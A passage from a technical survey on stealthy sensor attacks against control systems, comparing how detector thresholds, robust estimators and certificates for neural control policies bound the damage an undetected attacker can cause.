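| 0.2 | 4.9 degrees | 370 steps | 1.27 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 degrees | 22 steps | 1.27 | 2.3 |

Giving the thermometer less weight cuts the hidden deviation by more than half but raises the ordinary estimation error by only 9%. Murguia and Ruths likewise choose the estimator's gain to make the set of hidden errors as small as possible.

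*Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) compares a computed worst case of this kind with a real temperature-control experiment. A stealthy sensor attack raised the temperature by 3.64 °C, about 1.15 °C less than the computed worst case. The detector's output stayed almost exactly at the threshold during the attack, so a person looking at the plot would have noticed the attack.

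The table covers an attacker who never triggers an alarm, but an attacker can also hide among the false alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) finds that attacks that never trigger an alarm have a tightly bounded effect, while attacks that only keep alarms at the usual false-alarm rate can have an arbitrarily large one. In the first row of the table, replacing one routine false alarm with an innovation of 100 degrees shifts the estimate by 46 degrees. The threshold therefore bounds the attack's effect only if someone responds to the first alarm.

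In *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) computed the most damaging attacks that would escape detection on power-grid models with 39 and 118 nodes. Detectors that learned the grid's normal behaviour reduced the damage by 15.5% to 55% compared with fixed rules, but undetected attacks remained possible in every case. The remaining damage depended on how much variation the detector accepted as normal, not on the type of detector.

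### Neural policies and the same ε

Certificates for neural policies, whether from bound propagation or smoothing, also assume a chosen disturbance bound. A policy certified for errors of up to 0.5 degrees on each of five thermometers has no guarantee if an attacker replaces one. Bound propagation could in principle cover this case by checking five boxes of readings, each with no limit on a different thermometer. To pass, the network would have to ignore any single reading that disagrees strongly with the rest, and ordinary training does little to encourage this. It is simpler to give the network only the median reading, which stays within 0.5 degrees of the truth even with two false thermometers, so a certificate for ε = 0.5 applies.

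Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, criticise earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning policies because automated tests or people can detect them. They train attackers under a limit on how much the statistics of the readings may change, instead of a limit on the size of each error. These attacks were much harder to detect, both for automated detectors and for participants in a small study. A certificate against such an attacker would have to cover every sequence of readings that the detector accepts. For the unstable reactor, those sequences include the growing false readings from the previous section, so no such certificate can exist if the attacker controls every sensor.
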